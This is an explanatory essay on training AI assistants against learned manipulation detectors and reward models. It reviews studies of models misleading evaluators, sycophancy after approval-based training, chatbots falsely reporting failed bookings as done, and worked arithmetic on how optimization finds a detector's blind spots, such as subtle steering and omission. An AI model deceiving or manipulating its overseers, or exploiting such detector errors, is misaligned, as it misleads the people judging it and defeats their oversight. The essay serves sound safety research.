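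In a later critique, other researchers examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the model saw it. For most questions, the text that was left didn't contain the answer. The reward models received none of the story. A model without the relevant text can only guess and then argue plausibly for its guess, and its reward doesn't favour true answers. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

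The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the story, used a model that could read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they withheld text again, accuracy was considerably lower, but it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment, so the missing text probably doesn't explain the whole original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. In programming, where about 30% of the task descriptions were cut off, they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws accounted for most of the effect.

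In their reply, the original researchers argued that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. The researchers had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate human supervisors who have no time to check long sources. This is a fair defence of using a poorly informed reward model, but a weaker one of cutting text from the policy's input, since few developers would want a model to answer questions about a story it hasn't been given. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much misleading behaviour ordinary training produces in question answering. The evaluators' errors are less in doubt, because they had the story and still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models.

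For manipulation, the disputed condition is also more realistic than it sounds. Someone labelling the assistant's message can't see the supplier's contract or the staff rota, so they are in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't been given the story. The comparison is imperfect because the assistant knows about the weekend, so it has an honest option that the model in the experiment often lacked.

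Reading the model's activations did not solve the problem either. One type of probe had scored an AUROC of 99.3% on a model trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained for approval. One possible reason is that a model that is guessing has no internal record of being wrong.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat the same problem mathematically. In their model, the evaluator can't see the true course of events *s*, only an observation *o*, such as a log file or the assistant's message. The evaluator has a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about what probably happened and judges the observation by its expected value,

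*G*obs(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*),

where *G*(*s*) is what the events are really worth to the evaluator and the sum runs over everything that might have happened. Choices between two observations then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected values in place of the scores. Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the difference between *G*obs and *G*, so it trains the policy to produce whatever looks best.

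Suppose the cheaper supplier is worth 10 to the overseer if the records stay online, and 2 if they go down for a weekend. A more expensive supplier with no downtime is worth 7. The cheaper supplier would take the records down for a weekend, but the assistant's message doesn't mention this. If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the message omits such a drawback, the cheaper supplier looks worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Training therefore favours recommending it over the more expensive one, although it is worth only 2. Hiding the downtime would score worse than recommending the more expensive supplier only if the overseer put the chance of an omission above 37.5%.

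But suspicion causes problems too. Suppose the plan has no drawbacks, but the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has left one out. With a short, honest message, the plan now looks worth only 6. Suppose the assistant instead attaches ninety pages of proof, and we subtract 3 for the time the overseer spends reading them. The plan then both looks and is worth 7, so the assistant gets a higher reward for wasting the overseer's time.

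In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it increases the evaluator's overestimates. In the second, overjustification, the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does worse as a result. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is optimal for *G*obs but not for *G* must show at least one of these failures, compared with one that is optimal for *G* but not for *G*obs. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages.

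A second result is that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, the choices may not reveal what the evaluator values. If a silent message looks worth 9.2, the overseer might value the plan at 10 without a hidden weekend and at 2 with one. The same figure also fits an overseer who values these outcomes at 9 and 11 and would be delighted by the concealment. Unless other comparisons fix one of these values, as they do in some situations, more data of this kind cannot distinguish the two overseers. In a small simulation, ordinary training failed in all four settings. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

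The theory assumes an evaluator whose choices follow from definite beliefs, and real people are less consistent. But it still shows that knowing how the assistant behaves, including how often it hides things, would help. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would on average rate the assistant correctly. Overseers could estimate how often it hides things by occasionally investigating thoroughly.

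### Training on what users like

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

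Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version based on the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case fits the argument about labels, since the people being flattered rated the flattery highly. It isn't a controlled test, because the company made several changes at once, and the company calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The flattery was also so blatant that within two days of the full release, the company could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong. It might not have noticed a subtler fault so quickly. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term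 feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In effect, this replaces labels people give during the conversation with labels the same people give afterwards.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using an automated tool that summarises conversations without exposing users' data. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers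 also sometimes gave the more harmful response a higher score.

Not all of these exchanges are manipulation. Users often asked for the verdicts they got, and fabrication was rare compared with sycophantic agreement. Sharma and colleagues also say the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. But an outside tool flagged conversations that users liked, as we would expect if people are poor judges of how they are being influenced.

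Some users later revealed how the conversation had affected them. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and often regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about the same size, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, and most still held them, though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Asking users again later would have corrected many labels in the first group but few in the second. The method could detect harm only when users revealed it in the same conversation, so these counts are weak evidence of how common either outcome is.

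### Helping people to judge better

One way to help a weak judge is to show it an honest answer for comparison. *But what is your honest answer?* tests this with a method called JUSSA, short for "Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives". The researchers use a single example to fit a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations while it writes. The vector is meant to make the model answer honestly even when the prompt invites dishonesty. The judge then sees both the original and steered answers and scores the original.

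In the first test, a small model commented on 300 short poems. One prompt asked for an objective answer, and the other told the model that the user really liked the poem. An LLM judge that scored each comment separately gave the comment from the second prompt a higher sycophancy score for 42.3% of the poems and the same score for 57.0%. With the steered alternatives, it scored the comment from the second prompt higher for 76.7%. A judge that saw both original comments together did so for 88.7%, but in practice the matching honest comment isn't available.

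The researchers also wrote prompts for 13 types of manipulation, including strategic omission and artificial time pressure, with 40 questions for each. Seeing the alternative raised the manipulation scores of the provoked answers more than those of the ordinary ones, most clearly when the model had promoted itself or claimed a consensus that didn't exist. The ordinary answers' scores also rose somewhat, so keeping the old threshold would produce more false alarms. The method made little difference for false dichotomies, false credentials and false claims about causes, where even the side-by-side judge often saw no clear contrast.

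JUSSA looks promising for detecting omissions. If the steered version of the assistant's message mentions the weekend offline, a reader can see what the original left out. This only works if the assistant knows about the weekend and the steering makes it say so. The judges in these tests were small language models, so researchers still need to show that JUSSA helps people. They should also give some judges a second ordinary answer instead of an honest one, to find out how much of the gain comes simply from having two answers to compare.

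Other aids give judges more information or more time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many cheap judgments based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information, or letting evaluators question the AI system about what they can't see. Researchers have also had language models criticise each other's answers or debate in front of a human judge. However, Wen and colleagues note that most of this work has not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

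Thoroughly investigating a random sample of messages is expensive, but it shows how many manipulative ones the ordinary labels miss. Among the 9,215 messages labelled harmless in the invented dataset, 305 are manipulative. Investigators who checked a random 300 of these 9,215 messages against company records would find about ten manipulative ones, three of them well hidden. Ten examples are enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate but far too few to train a detector on.

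Developers could get more examples by having a model try to convince volunteers of claims known to be false, and recording which tactics work. Because the developers know the claims are false, they can label a message correctly even if it fools every volunteer. The records would also show how to manipulate people effectively, so the developers would have to keep them from anyone who wanted to use them for that purpose.

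### When the standard itself moves

All these remedies assume that people who learn the facts will judge them correctly. In Klenk's example, an AI system has led users to accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Telling them exactly what the assistant did would make no difference, because they no longer object to it. Their "harmless" labels would be correct by the test used so far.

This could happen gradually, without anyone intending it. Suppose a company retrains its detector every year on new labels from its users. If a year of conversations has made them more tolerant of flattery, the new detector penalises flattery less, the assistant flatters more, and users are even more tolerant when they label the next year's data. Agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal the change, since their standards would all be shifting in the same direction. To detect it, the company would need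 to have people label the same examples each year. If annotators called 40 out of 100 messages manipulative in the first year and only 28 of the same messages in the third, their judgments would have shifted. Comparing heavy users with people who rarely use the system would help show whether the system caused the shift.

People's concept of manipulation can also change for the better. People who learn how subscription traps work may start to call them manipulative, and a company that kept using its first year's labels would miss this improvement. Klenk argues that designers and regulators shouldn't give up their theory of manipulation just because users' judgments have changed, since what people think probably doesn't entirely determine what manipulation is. He leaves open how far they should revise it. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to accept, on grounds other than the changed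 labels themselves.

### Arguments that nobody can certify

Philosophy is a harder case because investigators can't check the answer the way they can check a claim about a supplier against the contract. Suppose the overseer asks the assistant whether a promise to someone who has died is still binding. The assistant offers a series of imaginary cases, each slightly different from the last, and after the sixth the overseer agrees that it isn't. Philosophy teachers often use this method, and it could be a fair way of drawing out what the overseer already thinks. But the assistant might instead have chosen cases that would lead most people to the same conclusion whether or not it was true.

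Annotators can still label some faults without knowing the right answer, such as misquoting a philosopher, using a word in two senses, or hiding an objection the assistant knows to be serious. Researchers could also have the assistant argue for the opposite conclusion with the same techniques. If it persuades people equally well of either conclusion, the techniques probably work regardless of which one is true. But both sides sometimes have good arguments, and annotators may be harsher on an argument whose conclusion they dislike.

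A detector could instead learn to recognise unfair argument in subjects with known answers, such as history or arithmetic, and then apply that skill to philosophy. The approach may work for tactics that also appear in philosophy, but the detector would miss any found only there. Researchers couldn't measure how many it missed, because philosophy lacks trusted labels.

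## Why might optimizing against a learned detector bring back edge-gaming?

Even with careful labels, a detector will misjudge some messages, and people will disagree about others. A system that loses reward for high detector scores may settle on borderline messages, which gain a lot and which only about half of informed people would call manipulative. It may also find messages that most people would call manipulative but that the detector scores as nearly harmless. Developers may struggle to tell these problems apart, because in both cases approvals go up and the penalty stays small. A heavier penalty fixes only the first problem, because it has little effect on messages the detector scores near zero.

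### Four messages and two detectors

Suppose the assistant has four ways to get its plan approved. It can give plain advice, invent a deadline, not mention the weekend offline, or steer the overseer subtly. The subtle way is to spend a week asking small questions that get the overseer complaining about costs before the new supplier comes up. The numbers are invented, and "gain" is the assistant's reward before any penalty.

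| Message | Gain | Share of people who say "manipulative" | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False urgency | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Selective omission | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Subtle steering | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The detector is almost exactly right about three of the messages and badly wrong about the fourth. The assistant's final score is its gain minus a weight λ times the detector's output. For comparison, a perfect copy of human judgment would always output the share of people who would call the message "manipulative".

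| Message | Perfect copy, λ = 1 | Learned detector, λ = 1 | Perfect copy, λ = 2 | Learned detector, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| False urgency | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Selective omission | **1.00** | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Subtle steering | 0.60 | **1.30** | −0.20 | **1.20** |

At a weight of 1, the assistant chooses selective omission even when the detector is a perfect copy. Half of the people asked don't object to the omission, so it receives only half the full penalty, which is less than its extra gain. This is edge-gaming against a flawless learned boundary, so learning the concept from examples doesn't prevent edge-gaming by itself. Developers can make plain advice score highest by raising the weight, λ, above about 1.11.

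With the learned detector, the assistant chooses subtle steering at a penalty weight λ of 1 and still chooses it at 2, because the penalty is λ times the detector's score and that score is close to zero for subtle steering. Plain advice beats subtle steering only when λ exceeds 8, and by then the penalty is large enough to favor vague messages over both. At λ = 9, plain advice scores 0.55 and subtle steering 0.50, but a vague message that commits to nothing, with a gain of 0.7 and a detector score of 0.01, scores 0.61, so the developers would have trained an assistant that avoids giving advice.

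If the detector were a perfect copy, subtle steering would not be the best choice at any weight. False urgency would be best at low weights, followed by selective omission and then plain advice as the weight rises. The assistant steers the overseer because the detector's one large mistake happens to fall on a message with a fairly high gain, not because steering works best.

Developers can't see this from the detector's scores. If the assistant used false urgency before training and subtle steering afterwards, its average score would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.10, which looks like success, while the share of people who object would have dropped only from 90% to 80%. To tell which failure they have, developers need fresh human judgments of the messages the trained assistant sends. If people split evenly and the detector's score is close to 0.5, the assistant has settled on a borderline case,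 and the developers have to decide how much they mind. If 80% of people object and the score is 0.10, the assistant has found an error in the detector, and changing the weight won't fix it.

An optimized system doesn't send messages at random, so a detector's small errors can matter more than they would on random messages. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* raises the natural objection, about reward models in general, that a model that is wrong in some places should do harm only in those places. The objection would be right if messages arrived at random, because subtle steering might then be one message in a thousand, and the detector's mistake about it would hardly matter.

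### How selection magnifies rare errors

Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest kind of optimization to analyse. The system writes *n* drafts, scores them and sends the one with the highest score. Its parameters don't change. Suppose 0.1% of its drafts are high-scoring errors, meaning manipulative drafts that outscore all the rest. The system then sends an error whenever the *n* drafts include at least one.

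A single draft avoids being an error with probability 0.999. If the drafts are independent, all *n* avoid it with probability 0.999ⁿ, so

*P*(the chosen draft is an error) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each draft independently has a 0.1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 9.5% with 100 drafts, about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 95% with 3,000. Selection can therefore make an error the usual outcome, even when the error rate is too low for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

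The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far this selection has moved the system from its normal behaviour. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new system's probability of producing an output and the old system's, averaged over the new system's outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two systems behave identically.

For best-of-*n*, the divergence can be worked out without knowing anything about the messages. Give each draft a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the fraction of ordinary drafts that score below it. For a single random draft, every value of *u* is equally likely, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of *n* drafts has a rank below *u* only if all *n* do, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. That density is also how many times more likely selection has made a draft of rank *u*. The divergence is therefore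 the average of

ln(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹) = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*,

taken over the selected drafts. The average of ln *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, which gives

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (a little less if some drafts have tied scores). In a 200-word message, that is about 0.03 nats per word. The selected messages can read very much like the system's usual ones, and most of them can still be errors.

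Worryingly, the divergence needed to exploit the detector's errors grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. A system that produced only these one-in-a-thousand errors, in their usual proportions, would have a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If better training data made the errors ten times rarer, the same shift would take 9.2 nats. Each tenfold improvement in the detector adds only 2.3 nats to the required divergence.

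Most detector errors don't help a system earn more reward. Some are false alarms, which lower the reward, and some are clumsy manipulations that persuade no one even when the detector misses them. But manipulation tends to make messages more persuasive, which is why a system would use it, so selection favours the harmful errors. Suppose that 2% of the messages the detector scores at 0.1 are manipulative. Suppose also that honest messages have an average persuasiveness of 1.0 and manipulative ones 1.4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 13% of the messages with a persuasiveness of 1.4 are then manipulative, rising to 53% at 1.6 and 89% at 1.8. The detector gives all of these messages the same score, so a system that picks the most persuasive ones will tend to pick manipulation that the detector missed.

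### Low error without low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare a learned reward function's average error on its data with the regret of the policy trained on it, meaning how far that policy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward function. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which the error stays that low and the regret is large.

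The four messages show how. Suppose subtle steering makes up one in a thousand of the test messages and plain advice nearly all the rest. The detector is wrong by 0.7 about subtle steering and right about plain advice, so its average error is about 0.0007. We can treat the perfect copy's scores as the true ones. At a weight of 1, the assistant sends a message worth 0.60 when it could have sent one worth 1.00, a regret of 0.40. At a weight of 2, it sends one worth −0.20 when it could have sent one worth 0.90, a regret of 1.10. Doubling the weight didn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it nearly tripled the regret because the developers now care twice as much about steering that the detector misses.

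The guarantee is hard to use for the same reason. If a message makes up a share *q* of the test data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/*q* on that message. To be sure the detector is within 0.1 of the right answer on a one-in-a-million message, developers would need an average error below one in ten million. No test in the manipulation literature has come close to that precision, and the human labels are much noisier.

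Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training discourages the policy from changing much. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence between the trained and original policies. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the assistant originally sends plain advice 99.9% of the time and subtle steering 0.1%, and that at a weight of 1 the learned detector's scores for them are 0.95 and 1.30. With β at 0.1, the trained assistant steers the overseer in about 3% of its messages. With β at 0.05 it does so in 52%, and with β at 0.03 in 99%. The penalty works well at 0.1 and hardly at all at 0.03, but developers who trust the detector have no obvious reason to prefer one over the other.

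Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Instead of people, they used a large "gold" reward model as the standard of truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-*n*, they found that the gold score roughly followed

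*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the two constants depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.) The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. A thousand samples correspond to a *d* of about 2.4, and whether that is before or after the peak depends on how good the reward model is. Larger reward models and more training data improved the result. By current standards the models were tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that such a peak exists than of where it would be for a detector built today. It also measured departures from another model's judgments, which may be easier or harder to copy than people's.

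In the later paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that whether the decline must happen depends largely on how common extreme errors are. If very large overestimates are not exponentially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward at a small KL divergence while being no more useful than the model it started from. If large errors are rare enough, and unrelated to an output's true quality, optimization still makes the policy more useful. A manipulation classifier has an advantage here because its output is a probability, so it can't understate the penalty by more than λ. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no such limit. But covert manipulation violates the second condition, that errors be unrelated to quality, because people don't label manipulation they fail to notice.

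### Why the errors are there to be found

All of this assumes that a well-trained detector has serious errors somewhere. Yudkowsky gave the classic argument that it must have them in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay about Hibbard's plan to have machines learn to recognise human happiness and then value it.

Yudkowsky retells an old story that he could never trace to a source and that may not be true. Researchers for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs they had kept back. But when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

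A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them into positive and negative is 2 raised to that number, and each way is a possible concept. Any practical set of labels rules out some of these concepts but leaves an enormous number that agree with every label. Which one a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others. A machine trained on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats may or may not later count a molecular smiley face as a smile, because both answers fit its training data perfectly.

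A manipulation detector trained on film dialogue could likewise learn to recognise manipulation in general or only the kind common among film characters. The two concepts agree on nearly every dialogue in a film dataset, but they differ on a week of small questions about costs.

Yudkowsky adds a second consideration, about borderline cases more than errors. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to withdraw her life support. A learner could study any number of living and dead people from ancient Greece without finding out what to do about her. None of them were on life support, so the considerations that divide people over her case would not have affected how anyone labelled them. An assistant under pressure can produce new cases of this sort. For instance, it might learn to tell from each manager's typing when they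 are tired, and time its honest requests accordingly. People would have to argue about whether that is manipulation, and labels collected before that argument can't contain the answer.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario refuted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected that it requires a machine intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. In a June 2006 email to Yudkowsky, he complained that the tank story was about a primitive network he had never proposed to use. He had already changed his plan in 2004, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning what human happiness is and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises.

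Yudkowsky replied the next day that the size of the network is irrelevant. A network as big as a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could just as well have learned about clouds. The result is foolish only in comparison with what the programmers had in mind. He also explained why feedback would arrive too late. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them. Once it is strong enough to make them, they vastly outnumber the frowns of anyone who objects. He had made much the same point in a 2003 exchange with Hibbard on the same mailing list, using the example of tiny mannequins that satisfy a recogniser of happy faces.

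Yudkowsky and Hibbard came closest to agreeing on a point of wording. Yudkowsky said that telling two pictures apart is easy for any intelligent system, but that sorting them as the programmers would is a different matter. Later that June, Hibbard accepted the distinction and reworded his claim to say that a sufficiently intelligent system will classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He said it can't match everyone in ambiguous cases, but it will match the general consensus wherever there is one. In his view, there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

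In the terms used here, Hibbard accepted that there would be borderline cases but denied that there would be detector errors. He has turned out to be largely right on the narrow question, since a current language model, if asked, will answer that a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would not be a galaxy full of happy people. The counting argument showed only that the labels don't prevent a learner from picking a bad concept, not that it would pick one. A model trained on much of what people have written also has a far better inductive bias for the task than a network trained on a hundred photographs.

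But Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that if people's agreement defines happiness, as Hibbard proposes, the system has an incentive to produce whatever its learned concept counts as people agreeing. The same problem arises, as described earlier, when a manipulation detector is retrained each year on labels from users whom the assistant has influenced.

According to the essay, even a perfect recogniser may be the wrong thing to optimize. A machine that could identify smiles perfectly could still get more of them by wiring people's faces into position. Similarly, a flawless detector of manipulative messages would not stop an assistant from getting approval in other ways. For example, the assistant could write a message with nothing manipulative in it and send it to the one manager who never opens attachments.

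### Does a learned boundary at least hide its loopholes?

A trained detector has no wording to exploit, which is an advantage against a system that looks for gaps by reasoning, especially if the system has few chances to test its ideas.

During training, a policy gets a very large number of attempts and can find gaps in the detector by trial and error. A numerical score makes this easier than a rule that only permits or forbids. If rewording a message lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.52, the policy learns which kind of change helps, even though both versions are still above the threshold for manipulation. A capable policy may not need many attempts, because it was probably trained on much of the same text that the labellers have read and can predict what they would overlook.

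The lack of a written rule also makes gaps harder for developers to find. A lawyer can read a draft regulation and see that it doesn't specify how prominent a disclosure must be, but nobody can read a detector's parameters and see that it doesn't cover small questions asked over several days. Developers have to find such gaps by trial and error, as the policy does, and usually with fewer trials.

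### The dispute over Barnett's post

The strongest modern version of Hibbard's position is from Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett addressed it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that they had long thought it hard both to specify a function that ranks outcomes about as an ordinary person would and to build an AI system that cares about maximizing that function. He claimed that GPT-4 had made the first task much easier than they had expected, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get a sensible answer "with fidelity approaching an average human". In his view, developers could soon use such a model as an explicit value function, which earlier writers had supposed people would need to extract from human brains with great difficulty.

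His favourite contrast was between GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In Yudkowsky's example, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true in ways that kill her. GPT-4 responds to requests by doing roughly what people mean.

Much of the argument that followed was about who had believed what in 2008, and it went badly. Barnett had said plainly that he was *not* accusing MIRI of thinking that advanced AI would fail to understand people, but Yudkowsky's reply in the comments on Barnett's post largely denied that accusation. Yudkowsky's main point was that getting a concept into a system's predictions is different from getting it into the system's preferences, and that progress on predictions is little evidence about preferences. Barnett answered that his claim was about a function that developers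 can call and read the answer from, not about the system's predictions or preferences.

A manipulation detector is also trained on human judgments, so a short exchange between Barnett and Nate Soares of MIRI is relevant to it. Barnett asked whether ordinary people can single out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for, and added that if they can, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares said that they can't, at least not directly and not in a form suitable for connecting to a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett found this strange, since it seemed to imply that either nobody can do it or only extraordinary people can. Soares then allowed that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, if the result didn't have to be in a form that such an optimizer could use.

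Soares's answer is consistent, even if it sounds evasive. People can judge the outcomes they come across, but their judgment can still be a poor target for a search through every possible outcome. The evaluators described earlier knew what a wrong answer was, yet they accepted more of them after a model had trained for approval, because they had only three minutes and the model had learned what convinces people in that time. A judge "about as good as humans", which is Barnett's standard for an adequate solution, would have some version of the same weakness. When another commenter summarised Barnett's proposal as a very short program that asks GPT what is good, someone replied that a program could also telephone a stranger and ask. As others in the thread pointed out, the comparison is a little unfair, because a language model can follow every step of another system's reasoning and a stranger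 on the phone can't. But nobody would expect the stranger's answers to remain reliable over ten thousand calls designed to get a yes.

Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, gave a more testable version of the requirement in the same thread. He thinks current language models do care about our preferences in a sense, but he is unsure whether this would survive a large increase in optimization pressure. He would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks without extra filters on their inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and it is a fair analogy for that pressure. The model has learned the rule and applies it to almost every request, but someone who tries enough wordings finds one where it doesn't.

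The disagreement was also about whether training corrects wrong preferences as it corrects wrong beliefs. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. An assistant that is mistaken about the supplier's prices will make other mistakes as a result, and training will tend to correct them. But if the detector underrates subtle steering, nothing later in the policy's training exposes the mistake, because the detector's score is the only training signal about manipulation. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose which errors are punished. If they include plenty of examples of good and bad conduct in the training signal, the system is punished for misjudging those just as surely as for misjudging prices. The objection holds for messages that somebody has labelled correctly, but optimization moves the policy towards messages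 without correct labels, where Bensinger's argument applies.

### Understanding a concept and maximizing a score

Reward models usually start out as pretrained language models, so they should contain all of the language model's knowledge, as Stephen McAleese observed in the discussion of Barnett's post. If that knowledge includes the fact that a week of leading questions is manipulative, the detector built from the model has it available. A good enough understanding might therefore seem to close the gap by itself.

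A detector that understands manipulation won't necessarily use that understanding, because it is trained to predict the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. Understanding manipulation better than the annotators might even help it predict their oversights more precisely. The detector also may not understand manipulation well. Barnett's examples were mostly matters of common sense, and in the study of sales chats described earlier, two recent models, neither its maker's strongest, were only somewhat better than guessing at spotting replies that exploited a customer's circumstances.

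Even a detector that understood the concept and used its understanding would be safe to maximize only if it had no large error on any high-gain message that the policy could reach. We normally test understanding only on the messages that turn up. A detector that is wrong about 0.1% of drafts is excellent for checking a single draft, but it will misjudge about one in a set of a thousand, and choosing the best-scoring draft from that set can favor the one it misjudged.

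The best argument for Barnett's side comes from the same arithmetic, which also shows that modest selection does little harm. With ten drafts, the chance of sending one of those errors is 1%. A year later, Barnett wrote that current language models generally carry out instructions as their users intend and don't drive them to destructive extremes. Many of these models had been trained against learned reward models, so a score can be useful without being flawless. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that AI systems of intermediate ability don't need motivations that we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard, because we don't need to build systems that pursue long-term outcomes in that way. For a detector, this replaces a question about concepts with one about quantities, namely how rare its high-gain errors are and how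 many nats of optimization a developer applies before the policy reaches them.

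## What happened when models were trained against learned detectors?

Researchers have trained language models against several kinds of detector, with very different results. In one set of experiments, a model ended up lying in 8% of its answers with a sensitive detector and 93% with a less sensitive one. The detectors looked for lies, harmful advice, sycophancy or cheating, so the evidence about manipulation is indirect. The experiment most like the case of the assistant and its overseer is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They trained chatbots to win users' approval, found that the chatbots became manipulative, and then tried to filter the manipulation out.

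### Training on simulated approval

The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing matched pairs. The updated policy held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

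The conversations took place in four environments, with about 128,000 different openings in all:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a problem such as gambling or drinking, and they rate the chatbot higher if it supports what they are tempted to do.
- **Booking assistance.** Users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The chatbot's booking tool returns an error that users can't see, and they tend to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions it.
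- **Action advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Political questions.** Users rate the chatbot higher for agreeing with them.

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all the conversations about therapy and bookings. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users' worst plans, and the advice chatbot was leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices. The booking chatbot claimed failed bookings had gone through, raised doubts about whether the user should book, or acted as though it hadn't tried to book. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

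Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers reran the therapy environment with a mixed population of users. Most gave higher ratings for sound advice. The rest still rewarded encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these exploitable users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

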